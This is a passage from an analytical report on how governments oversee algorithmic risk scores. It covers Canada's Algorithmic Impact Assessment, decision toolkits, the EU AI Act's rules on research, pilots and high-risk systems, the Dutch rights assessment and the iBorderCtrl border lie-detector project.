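The ministry's defense is that a project remains research until its predictions can affect someone. Its analysts used past data and anonymized the records before modeling, and nothing published suggests that a score from the project changed anyone's sentence or supervision. According to the study, it had no immediate impact on operational decisions. A ministry that already scores people on probation should test whether its scores can be improved, and these tests showed that some sensitive or hard-to-obtain data was of little use. If the ministry had abandoned the project in April 2025,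 as Statewatch wanted, the public might never have learned this.

But the 2023 promise ruled out only "direct" changes, and Setchi and colleagues recommend indirect ones. They advise the prison and probation service to include prison behavior in its future predictors of violence and to consider boosting machines for the next generation of tools. They also want police forces to be able to keep old data for research. These recommendations are ordinary for a study meant to improve risk assessment, which the ministry had said was the aim from the start, but they make "research purposes only" a misleading description of the project.

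Statewatch argues that development begins when the state starts building a model to profile people, whatever it calls the work. On this view, the reference to "future operationalisation" in the planning documents is enough to make the project development. The argument is strongest on privacy, because officials moved sensitive records between agencies during the research, before anyone had decided whether to use the results. It is weaker as a general rule, because it would treat a failed test much like a system in daily use and give agencies less reason to test systems before using them.

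The two projects also differed in who could question them during development. The ministry consulted its own ethics advisory group, officials from other departments and 12 senior probation officers, and it completed data protection impact assessments. The West Midlands committee had no more power to refuse a project than those the ministry consulted, but outsiders could read the claimed precision, the admission of the flaw and the reasons for the vote within months. The law also has to distinguish research from other work, for instance where the European Union exempts AI research from its rules, and it cannot rely on what a project's owner calls it.

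The next decision may be easy to miss, because adding prison incidents to the existing probation score would update a tool that staff already use, perhaps with no obvious moment for anyone to object. The ministry's new advisory panel on predictive tools might not see the change, because it deals with children. The research stage could reasonably end when someone first proposes changing a live score because of the study. The ministry could then publish the expected change in wrong flags and name the official who has to approve the proposal.

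## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and tools for deciding earlier

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a new system to help make decisions about people. They must also publish the results, and the riskiest systems need approval from a department's top official or from ministers. The rules apply to pilots as well as full deployments. But departments score their own systems, no score rules a system out, and researchers had found only 18 published assessments by 2024. The process also starts only after a department has a project to assess. Three newer tools, from the United States and the Philippines, are meant to help agencies decide whether to build or deploy a system at all, but nobody has shown that any of them has changed a decision.

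### What the directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets administrative rules for the federal government, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and to older systems they have significantly changed since then.

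According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is not one of them, because its governing law places it outside the directive. This is a large gap, since the agency is the closest Canadian counterpart of the Dutch tax authority, whose childcare benefits model did so much damage. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, and it does not cover provinces or cities, which leaves out most child protection work.

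Within those 97 institutions, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to technology ranging from simple rules to machine learning. A system that gives an official a score or sorts applications by complexity is covered even if the official makes the final decision. Dutch parents, by contrast, lost their right to an explanation of the algorithm as soon as a human reviewer handled their case. The Canadian directive exempts systems that only do calculations or apply a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age.

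The directive does not cover research and experiments, because the secretariat did not want to burden researchers or discourage departments from trying new technology. A department does not need to complete an assessment to run a prototype on sample data, or in a test environment where the results do not affect real clients. The directive applies once the results contribute to decisions about even a few real clients. Amsterdam's live pilot would therefore have needed an assessment, but a silent test probably would not. A department that plans to deploy its prototype must still prepare to comply while building and testing it.

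This boundary is clearer than the one in the English homicide prediction project, where the Ministry of Justice and its critics disagreed about what "research" meant. The Canadian rules also cover research that later changes a live system. A department that upgrades a system's analytical capabilities must treat it as new and assess it again, although routine retraining does not count as an upgrade. Adding a new group of predictors to an existing risk score probably would.

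*Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guide to the questionnaire, tells departments to complete it at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes into use. Departments publish the second version on the government's open data site as the final result. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

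### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, and the answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce the risks.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
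| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating and whether the system serves disadvantaged groups. The impact questions are about effects on people's rights, health and income, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. The data questions cover whether the department uses personal information and what it has done to reduce bias. The mitigation questions cover data quality, privacy, audit trails and ways to appeal.

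A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If it earns 61 mitigation points, or 79%, it stays there. One more point would let the department deduct 15% from the raw score, lowering it to 76.5, or 45%, and moving the system to Level II. The deduction changes the level only for systems near a boundary, so a system with a raw score of 110 would be at Level III either way.

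The level matters because it determines the department's duties. The table gives the main ones in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
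| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official. Departments must also explain results. At Level I they only have to publish a general explanation of common outcomes, but at higher levels they must give reasons to each person they refuse a benefit or service.

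In the example above, one extra mitigation point would therefore remove the need for a human decision and for the deputy head's approval. Better safeguards are a fair reason to relax some duties, but it is odd that a department could avoid human review by scoring well in an area such as privacy.

The weights are also debatable. A system with the maximum points for impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and be rated Level II. No real system would have such an extreme profile, but the example shows that a system can have a low total score and still affect people severely.

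The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. The guide tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score means fewer safeguards, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions, where not knowing counts as low risk. A department that has never checked whether its system works worse for some groups could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

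### A benefit-claims tool at Level I

One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning tool for managing the workload of benefit claims. When asked what the system could do, the department chose the option for analyzing large data sets to categorize, process and triage. It also reported that it had changed its process to prioritize active claims.

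The answers came to 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. On the current scale, 30 out of 169 is 18%, well within Level I. The 29 mitigation points are 38% of the maximum, far below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the final score was also 30. The low mitigation score made no difference to the system's level, because mitigation can only lower a level and this system was already at the lowest one.

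Level I brought few duties. The results list no peer review, no public notice and no analysis of how the system affects different groups of people. Under the 2023 directive, the department needed no special approval and could let the system make decisions without a person's direct involvement, but it had to publish a general explanation of common results.

The department did describe some safeguards, including a separate branch that reviews contentious issues claimants have not declared, and recalculation of a claim by officers if the client asks about it. The latter suggests that some files are not recalculated unless someone asks. Those clients would need to know that there is something to ask about, and at Level I the department does not have to tell them about the system. The low score may still be reasonable for a tool that mainly changes the order of work, although the model in the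 Dutch scandal also only chose which files to check, and it had serious effects on families.

### How far departments comply

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, reports 18 published assessments five years after the directive began. Legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the open government portal, "and some are".

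Eighteen seems very few for a government of this size. The first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). But these figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because they come from different years, many AI systems play no part in decisions about people, and some of those that do are too old for the directive or belong to exempt agencies. Measuring compliance would require a count of the systems that need an assessment, and no such count appears to exist.

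It is also unclear how many assessments came out late. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat staff raised the timing of publication in their *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The 2023 version of the directive then required departments to release the final results before a system goes into use. The Treasury Board can penalize departments that break the rules, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a system that nobody has assessed.

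The limited evidence from outside auditors comes from a province, not the federal government. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that provincial staff visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and that a security tool rated about 60% of those sites unsafe. Only 3% of staff had completed the province's training on responsible AI use. These findings concern everyday use of AI websites and provide little evidence about risk models. But they suggest that a government's formal rules can miss much of the AI its employees use, as Johnson and colleagues found in US cities.

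### Objections and revisions

Canadian departments assess their own systems, a weakness that *AI Governance on the Ground* (World Privacy Forum, 2024) also identifies in other governments' tools. A team that wants to launch its system has a reason to choose the milder answer when the right one is unclear. The World Privacy Forum also warns that people can misread such scores or get them wrong, especially without good guidance.

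Peer review is the main check on self-scoring, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only for systems rated Level II or higher. A department that scores its system too low may therefore avoid the review that would have caught the mistake. Random checks of Level I assessments would be a cheap way to catch these mistakes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed several changes in late 2024. Under its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a senior official would have to approve each assessment, and the department would send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive before using it. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) adds that peer reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. Departments would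 also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and act on what they found.

The approval requirement is now in force and gives each assessment a responsible official, though usually one from the department that wants the system. The log of complaints and overrides may be the more useful idea, because it would produce evidence about what happens to people after launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also lengthened the questionnaire in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an earlier edition of which had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. More questions may give a fuller picture, though the same people still answer them.

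Critics also object that a high score does not forbid anything, since even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board agrees. The Board can still refuse, which the West Midlands ethics committee never could, but the directive lacks a standard for when it should. The directive requires departments to set up tests for bias before launch, but sets no limit on wrong flags and no minimum precision. A single limit for all systems would make little sense, since some wrong flags do far more harm than others. Each department could instead state in its first assessment which test results would end the project, as Amsterdam's team did informally for bias.

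Affected people have a small part in the process. The four consultation questions are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points, or 87%, and get the full deduction. Talking to federal colleagues can also count as consultation. The secretariat consulted outside groups when it designed the questionnaire, but that doesn't replace asking the people a particular system will score. Even asking them may not be enough, since Amsterdam went ahead against its Participation Council's advice.

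The last objection is that the assessment comes too late. By the start of the design phase, a department has usually settled on a project and a reason for automating. The questionnaire covers those reasons, and departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) also advises them to study the directive before adopting AI. But a department fills in the questionnaire to learn which duties apply to its system, and doesn't have to compare that system with alternatives such as hiring more staff or simplifying a form. The public sees only the second assessment, after the department has built the system and spent the money. Similar reviews in the European Union and the United States can have the same weakness if agencies complete them after choosing a system.

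### A guidebook for deciding whether to build

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) trace many failures of government AI to the first choices about which problem to solve and how. They note that teams often discuss whether the data can support an idea only after they have invested in it, when they are reluctant to give it up. In one of their examples, Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for over two years before discovering that more than 90% of the cases it flagged were false.

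The researchers wanted questions that agencies would find useful to ask before building anything. They contacted 19 US human services agencies, and four took part. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 advocates from community groups. Participants first came up with their own questions about whether to pursue an AI tool, then commented on questions from earlier sessions. This order reduced the risk that later participants would repeat earlier ideas.

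The result was 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modeling, and 24 on how the agency would run the tool. Some are basic but easy to skip, such as what evidence shows that the problem exists and that technology could help. For another, staff imagine that the tool achieves its target perfectly, then consider what problems this might cause elsewhere. That question would have been useful for the Dutch model, because perfect detection of missing signatures would have sent even more families into debt.

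In the proposed process, a facilitator chooses the topics and decides who should attend. The group discusses a shorter list of questions (for goals, 19 of the 52) and can add others. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished work and the main arguments against it. The agency publishes the report and holds public meetings. The researchers had planned to require consensus, but participants found this impractical.

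Some frontline workers worried about speaking up in front of managers. One wanted compulsory attendance, so that busy staff would not skip the meetings and leave them to a self-selected few. The same worker and one other suggested that frontline workers could meet separately first and then present their views together.

One developer's account shows why such meetings might be useful. Agency leaders asked the developer's team for an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to "get them away from this", because the model would have produced many false positives and each investigation would have intruded on someone's life. The developers already knew the idea was bad, but had no regular meeting where they could say so. A structured discussion would have given them that opportunity, although the leaders could still have insisted on the algorithm.

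### The fit assessment

*To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) offers a shorter method with clearer reasons to stop. The guide, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, has four steps. An agency first identifies a pressing problem and sets a measurable goal. It then lists possible solutions, including ones without AI. Next, it judges whether AI is viable and compares it with the alternatives. Finally, it publishes its reasoning.

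In the third step, the agency applies four criteria: evidence that this kind of system works for this purpose, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run the system, and the results of any risk assessment. An impact assessment like Canada's would cover only the last. For fraud detection, the alternatives include simple rules, better software for human reviewers, and helping people avoid mistakes.

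Each criterion comes with red flags, which should halt work at least until the agency has done more research. One red flag is a vendor's refusal to answer questions, even if the vendor says the answer is a trade secret. Several of the US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied bought systems from vendors who had done this.

Srinivasan and Laird also treat any attempt to predict social outcomes, such as reoffending or child abuse, as a red flag, because they consider AI ineffective at this. Taken literally, this red flag would halt nearly every system described so far. That goes too far for child protection, where the randomized trial in Northampton County found that risk scores helped supervisors direct services to children at higher risk. But the red flag would put the burden of proof on the agency, which seems right for a model that may be wrong about most of the people it flags.

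The guide also tells agencies to repeat the decision after testing and during deployment, and to disregard money already spent. At each point they can continue, return to an earlier stage or stop. But agencies have to write their own rules for turning the answers into a decision, so a determined manager could write lenient ones.

### Whether the agency is ready

A good model can still fail in an agency that cannot use it properly. *Beyond Model Readiness*, which a team linked to the Philippine education department published in May 2026, sets out five conditions to check before deployment:

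- Someone has clear authority to approve or refuse the system, and it fits into staff's work.
- The agency can obtain and share suitable data.
- Qualified people can review the results and act on them.
- Money will last beyond the pilot.
- The legal basis is settled, including consent and a way to challenge results.

A team uses the framework to decide whether a system is unready, or ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or wider deployment. It produces no score. Some gaps should stop a project, such as data sharing that may be illegal. Others, such as too few trained operators, might only restrict it to a pilot. This avoids a weakness of Canada's points system, which lets good answers in one area make up for bad ones in another.

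The five conditions come from two stalled school projects. The first estimates pupils' body measurements from photographs. Its developers built an early model within two months, then needed more than six months to arrange access to additional schools. About a dozen schools have used the tool. The team chose not to roll it out faster because its training data covered too narrow a range of pupils and places.

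The second project analyzes recordings of children reading aloud to find those who may struggle to learn. The team chose it after dropping an earlier idea because the necessary data did not exist. Internal reviewers demanded that, before any wider use, the team limit who could see a child's risk score, compare the system with existing screening methods and add safeguards against stigmatizing labels. They also wanted a formal route for referring children to help. The system remains in a limited pilot.

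### Do these tools change decisions?

The school projects come closest to providing evidence, since reviewers kept a promising system in a pilot until the institution was ready. But the researchers derived their framework from these decisions, so it cannot have caused them. They acknowledge that two cases from one education system do not validate it and that independent teams need to try it elsewhere. They also claim that each of the five conditions is necessary, which two cases cannot show.

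The agencies that worked on the Situate guidebook planned to try it, but the 2024 paper includes no results from those trials. Participants' approval of the questions is encouraging, although people who help write a tool may like it more than those who have to find time to use it. Kawakami and colleagues also cite research suggesting that organizations seldom adopt such toolkits. Srinivasan and Laird rely on case studies and existing research, and report no test of their method.

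All three tools are voluntary, so the agencies most likely to use them may be those already inclined to be careful. A fair test would offer a tool to randomly chosen agencies and compare how many proposals they and the other agencies dropped or changed, and why. At present, dropped proposals would be hard to count because an idea that an agency rejects early rarely leaves a public record. Srinivasan and Laird suggest that agencies consider documenting their decisions not to use AI, which would help other agencies facing the same choice and give researchers something to measure.

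## The European Union's AI Act and EU-funded research

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts most research and puts its main duties on whoever brings a system into use. Pilots on real people fall between the two, and the Act generally requires participants' consent for them, which Canada's directive does not. Most of the duties for public-sector risk models will apply only from December 2027, and some older systems have until August 2030. The EU also funds research into such systems. One project, a lie detector for border crossings called iBorderCtrl, led to two court judgments on how much the public may learn about a prototype.

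### A welfare score and the new timetable

A European city that builds a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, much as Amsterdam did, is both a "provider" and a "deployer" under the Act. It is the provider because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer because its staff use the system. If the city bought the model from a company, the company would normally be the provider and the city would have only the deployer's duties.

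The European Union changed the dates in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to its preamble, the delay was partly due to technical standards that were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

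| Stage of the welfare score | Main duty under the Act | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on past records | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Sandbox (optional) | Agree a plan with the authority | Provider | Every country needs a sandbox by August 2, 2027 |
| Pilot on real applicants | Get approval, register the test, obtain consent | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Before launch | Test the system, document it, register it | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
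| Before first use | Assess effects on rights, register the use | Deployer | December 2, 2027 |
| Launched before December 2027 | Meet the same requirements | Provider and deployer | August 2, 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

A city that launched its score in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before the high-risk rules applied, though the city would still have to comply with data protection law.

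### What counts as research

Article 2 has two relevant exemptions. The first, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that a university builds to study welfare errors and never offers to an agency would qualify. The city's model would not, because the city hopes to use it on applicants.

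The city can rely on the second exemption, which covers research, testing and development on any system before its launch. Whatever the city plans to do with the model later, it can train it on old applications, compare versions and check for bias without any duty under the Act. The British argument over whether a violence prediction project was "research only" would therefore matter less under the Act, because work on past records would be exempt either way.

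The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, evidently because a test outside the laboratory can affect people who never chose to take part in an experiment. Under the Act's definition, a real-world test counts as putting a system into service unless it meets all the conditions for such tests. A city that doesn't meet them has therefore legally put its system into service, even if it calls the system a pilot.

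According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempt research should still follow recognized ethical and professional standards and other EU law. But a preamble explains a law and does not itself create duties, so in practice the main legal limits on this research come from data protection law and from whoever funds the work.

### Piloting the score on real applicants

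*Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for a real-world test. The city must write a plan describing the test's aims, methods, length and population, and send it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the city may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last six months, and the city can extend it once by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Amsterdam's pilot would have fitted within that limit. Rotterdam, which still called its fraud score a pilot after four years, would have had to stop or acknowledge that it had deployed the system.

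An overworked authority could let a weak plan through by not replying. Still, someone outside the agency can refuse the pilot before it begins, a power that Amsterdam's Participation Council and the West Midlands ethics committee never had.

Outside law enforcement, people must give informed consent to take part in a test, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The city must also be able to reverse or disregard the model's results. These are strong legal protections, but consent is difficult when the person asking for it also decides whether an applicant can pay the rent. The city would have to convince applicants that refusing would not count against them.

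Consent can also distort the test. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 70 of them submit applications that need investigating. If only 40% of those 70 people agree to take part, compared with 80% of the others, the pilot has 772 people, 28 of whose applications need investigating, and the base rate falls from 7% to 3.6%. If the model flags 40% of the applications that need investigating and 10% of the rest, its precision would be about 23% among all applicants but about 13% in the pilot. The city might drop the model because it looks worse than it is. A different pattern of refusals could make the model look better than it is, and the city would have trouble telling which had happened.

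It is unclear whether a silent test needs consent too. The city would run its model on live applications outside a laboratory, which sounds like real-world testing. But the scores would not affect anyone, so the test also resembles the development work that the Act exempts. If regulators treat silent tests as real-world testing, cities will have less reason to run the safest kind of live test. Canada's directive probably does not restrict silent tests, which seems the better rule as long as data protection law applies.

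The city must also register its pilot in an EU database before starting. Annex IX of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, lists the required information, including an identification number and the provider's name and contact details. However, Article 71 makes entries for real-world tests visible only to the authorities and the European Commission unless the provider agrees to publish them. Applicants in the pilot would know about it because they had been asked to take part, but journalists and other residents might not.

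For now, these conditions have little force. The pilot rules have applied since August 2026, but the high-risk duties that come with a launch start in December 2027. Until then, a city that ignores Article 60 seems to risk only having its pilot treated as a launch, which does not yet bring those duties. Postponing the duties gave cities more time to prepare, but for over a year it also removed most of the reason to pilot a system under the Act's safeguards.

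### Testing in a sandbox

The city could instead apply to a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Under Article 57, the city and the authority agree on a plan, which can include a real-world test. The authority advises the city on how to comply with the Act. If the city follows the plan in good faith, the authority will not fine it for violations, but the city remains liable for any harm it causes. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that the city cannot reduce.

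In a sandbox, a provider working on certain public goals, including better public services, may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) highlights a particularly demanding condition, that this processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. The rule suits an early test well, because a city could learn how well its model scores old or incoming applications, but it could not act on any application the model flagged. To study how caseworkers respond to scores, the city would need another legal basis for using the data.

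### Duties before launch

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and deciding to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A score that selects welfare applications for investigation almost certainly falls into this category. Providers can argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares for a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people by automatically evaluating things such as their behavior or finances. The city therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its model only sorts the files and a person decides.

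As the provider, the city must manage risks, check its training data for bias and keep technical records. It must also test the model before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This comes close to requiring agencies to decide in advance what counts as failure. The weakness is that the city picks the thresholds. It also assesses its own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for this kind of system. Good technical standards would limit that freedom, so their absence matters.

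The 2026 changes may help cities look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union extended that permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A city using a vendor's model could therefore check for itself, under strict safeguards, how the model affects different ethnic groups, though the new permission does not require it to.

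As the deployer, the city must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It describes:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm each could suffer
- how staff will oversee the system, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not require it to publish the whole assessment. Since the 2026 changes, it can copy in relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work but makes it easier to treat the exercise as paperwork someone has already done.

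Article 49 requires the city to register the system as its provider and to register its use of the system as a public deployer. Article 49 was not postponed, but it depends on a high-risk classification that takes effect in December 2027, so the duty to register probably starts then too. Unlike the entry for the pilot, these entries are generally public. If a city buys a high-risk system and finds that the vendor has not registered it, the city may not use it. The city must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. This would have ended one injustice of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which parents did not know that a model existed.

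Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask to see a system's documents. Under the 2026 changes, they make the request through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the city if necessary. Equality bodies and their counterparts are better placed than the city to notice that a harmless-looking variable is a proxy for ethnicity, but they can only examine systems they know about.

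### The ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned selling, putting into service or using a system that relies "solely" on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban does not cover studying such a system on past records, but nobody may use Article 60 to test one on real people.

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A system is not exempt just because an official makes the final decision. The facts must connect the person to a crime, which a list of characteristics shared by other offenders does not do.

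The ban seems meant to stop models like the New South Wales one for newborns. A baby has done nothing, so any prediction that it will offend must come from its family and circumstances. A European agency that used such a model to choose families for support would probably break the law, even if it meant well. The English model for people on probation is harder to classify, because everyone it scored had a conviction. A past conviction is verifiable, but it is not a fact about the future crime that the model predicts, so a court might see the model as profiling with a criminal record added.

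The ban concerns predictions about people, so it clearly does not cover models that predict where burglaries will happen, even though police may then stop more people who live there. Nor does it cover a welfare score used to find mistakes in applications, since a mistake is not a crime. If the city trained the same model to predict criminal fraud from family size, income and address, the system would be much closer to being banned. The choice of target variable, usually a technical matter, could decide whether the system is legal.

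### Child-protection scores

Child protection is not clearly on the list of high-risk uses. Using a score to decide which families are offered a place on a support program could count as evaluating eligibility for an essential public service. A score like Allegheny County's, which is used to help decide whom to investigate, fits less well because an unwanted investigation is hard to describe as a service. Annex III separately lists tools for assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when they are used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, and a child welfare office is not usually one.

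One could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses covers child-protection scores, because child protection is part of social services and the Act exists to protect fundamental rights. Removing a child affects those rights about as severely as anything a government does, and a court might well accept the argument. The rule that profiling always makes a system high-risk doesn't settle the question, because it applies only to uses already on the list. If the list doesn't cover a child-protection score, the agency needs no fundamental rights assessment and no registration under Article 49, although a city scoring welfare applications needs both.

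The Commission was due to issue guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but after lawmakers had agreed on that year's amendments, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss still described them as a draft. The Commission can also add new uses to the list if they fall within the list's existing areas and are as risky as those already on it. Naming child protection would be a small change, and lawmakers seem to have little reason to want the present uncertainty.

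### The Dutch rights assessment

The Netherlands had its own assessment before the Act existed. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry, which published it in 2021. It is a set of questions for a group discussion, ideally among managers, data scientists, lawyers and the staff who will use the system.

The group first discusses why the agency wants an algorithm, then the data and the model, and then how staff will use the results. Finally, it identifies the rights at stake and how seriously the system would interfere with them. It also asks whether the system would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

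These last questions are the main difference from Article 27. The EU assessment covers a system's harms and how to manage them, so a city could complete every part of it without considering whether it needed the model. A group that completes the Dutch version honestly may conclude that the project should stop. For the welfare score, the group would have to compare the model with a clearer application form or a phone call to applicants who seem to have made a mistake.

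The Dutch assessment is still largely voluntary, although the lower house of parliament asked the government in 2022 to make it compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or help make decisions about them. The EU version will bind public bodies from December 2027, and a Dutch agency could use its answers from the national assessment to complete it.

There is little evidence on the tool's use. Utrecht University guided 15 assessments at Dutch public bodies and published the lessons in 2024. The assessments brought together people with different expertise but took a lot of their time. The university was assessing its own tool, and organizations that volunteer are probably more careful than most. Because all 15 assessments were guided, they also provide little evidence of how agencies would use the tool on their own. Discussing rights can expose a bad idea but can't measure a model's errors,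 as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

### iBorderCtrl

From September 2016 to August 2019, the EU's Horizon 2020 research program gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up border checks. The technology company European Dynamics led a group of companies, universities and border agencies. Travelers would upload their documents at home and then answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. Software from Manchester Metropolitan University looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed lying, and the result fed into a risk score for the human guard.

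The developers tested the lie detector on about 30 volunteers, after asking some of them to lie about what was in a suitcase. It was right roughly three-quarters of the time. With so few people, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. The volunteers were also acting in a laboratory, and may not have behaved like smugglers or frightened refugees.

Even if the figure were reliable, that accuracy would be poor for border screening. If 100 of 10,000 travelers were lying, a system that correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest travelers would catch 75 liars and wrongly flag 2,475 honest people, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

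The project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In 2019 a journalist from The Intercept tried the lie detector at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered all 16 questions honestly. The system classified four of the answers as false. One person's test cannot establish an error rate, but the result is consistent with a system that is wrong about a quarter of the time. No border force is known to have adopted the lie detector after the project ended.

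### What the ethics review could check

The EU reviews the ethics of research before funding it. Applicants describe the ethical issues in their proposal, and independent experts examine the projects that raise serious ones. The experts can set conditions, such as appointing an outside ethics adviser, and the funder can check on the project during the work. The funder can also end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable, or reject it before work begins, when refusal is least disruptive.

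Reviewers of iBorderCtrl could ask whether the volunteers had given proper consent and whether their recordings were secure. These are the traditional concerns of research ethics, which protects the people taking part in a study. The lie detector posed the greatest risk to future travelers, who were not taking part. Reviewers could ask about them too, and the project did produce papers on profiling and stigma. But nobody had decided which country would use the system or what would happen to a traveler with a high score, so reviewers had little to assess.

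The reviewers also could not know how well the lie detector worked, because the grant was meant to find out. But even without test results, they could have asked whether the science was strong enough to justify the attempt, since psychologists had long doubted that facial movements reliably reveal lies. The funder could also have made later payments depend on a proper laboratory test before anyone took the system to a border.

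### The fight over the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later sat in the European Parliament, asked in 2018 to see the project's papers, including its ethics and legal reports. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, mostly refused, to protect the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer challenged the refusal in court.

On December 15, 2021, the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor. It found that the agency had failed to deal with his request for documents on the project's approval. It also found that the agency had withheld too much, because parts of the reports discussed law and ethics in general terms and contained no trade secrets. But the court let the agency withhold details of the project's own methods and technology. It accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such tools are desirable and deserve public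 money, but considered that the duty to publish research results served that interest well enough and that the public could debate real use at borders later.

Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should have outweighed the companies' interests. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed his appeal on September 7, 2023, four years after the project ended.

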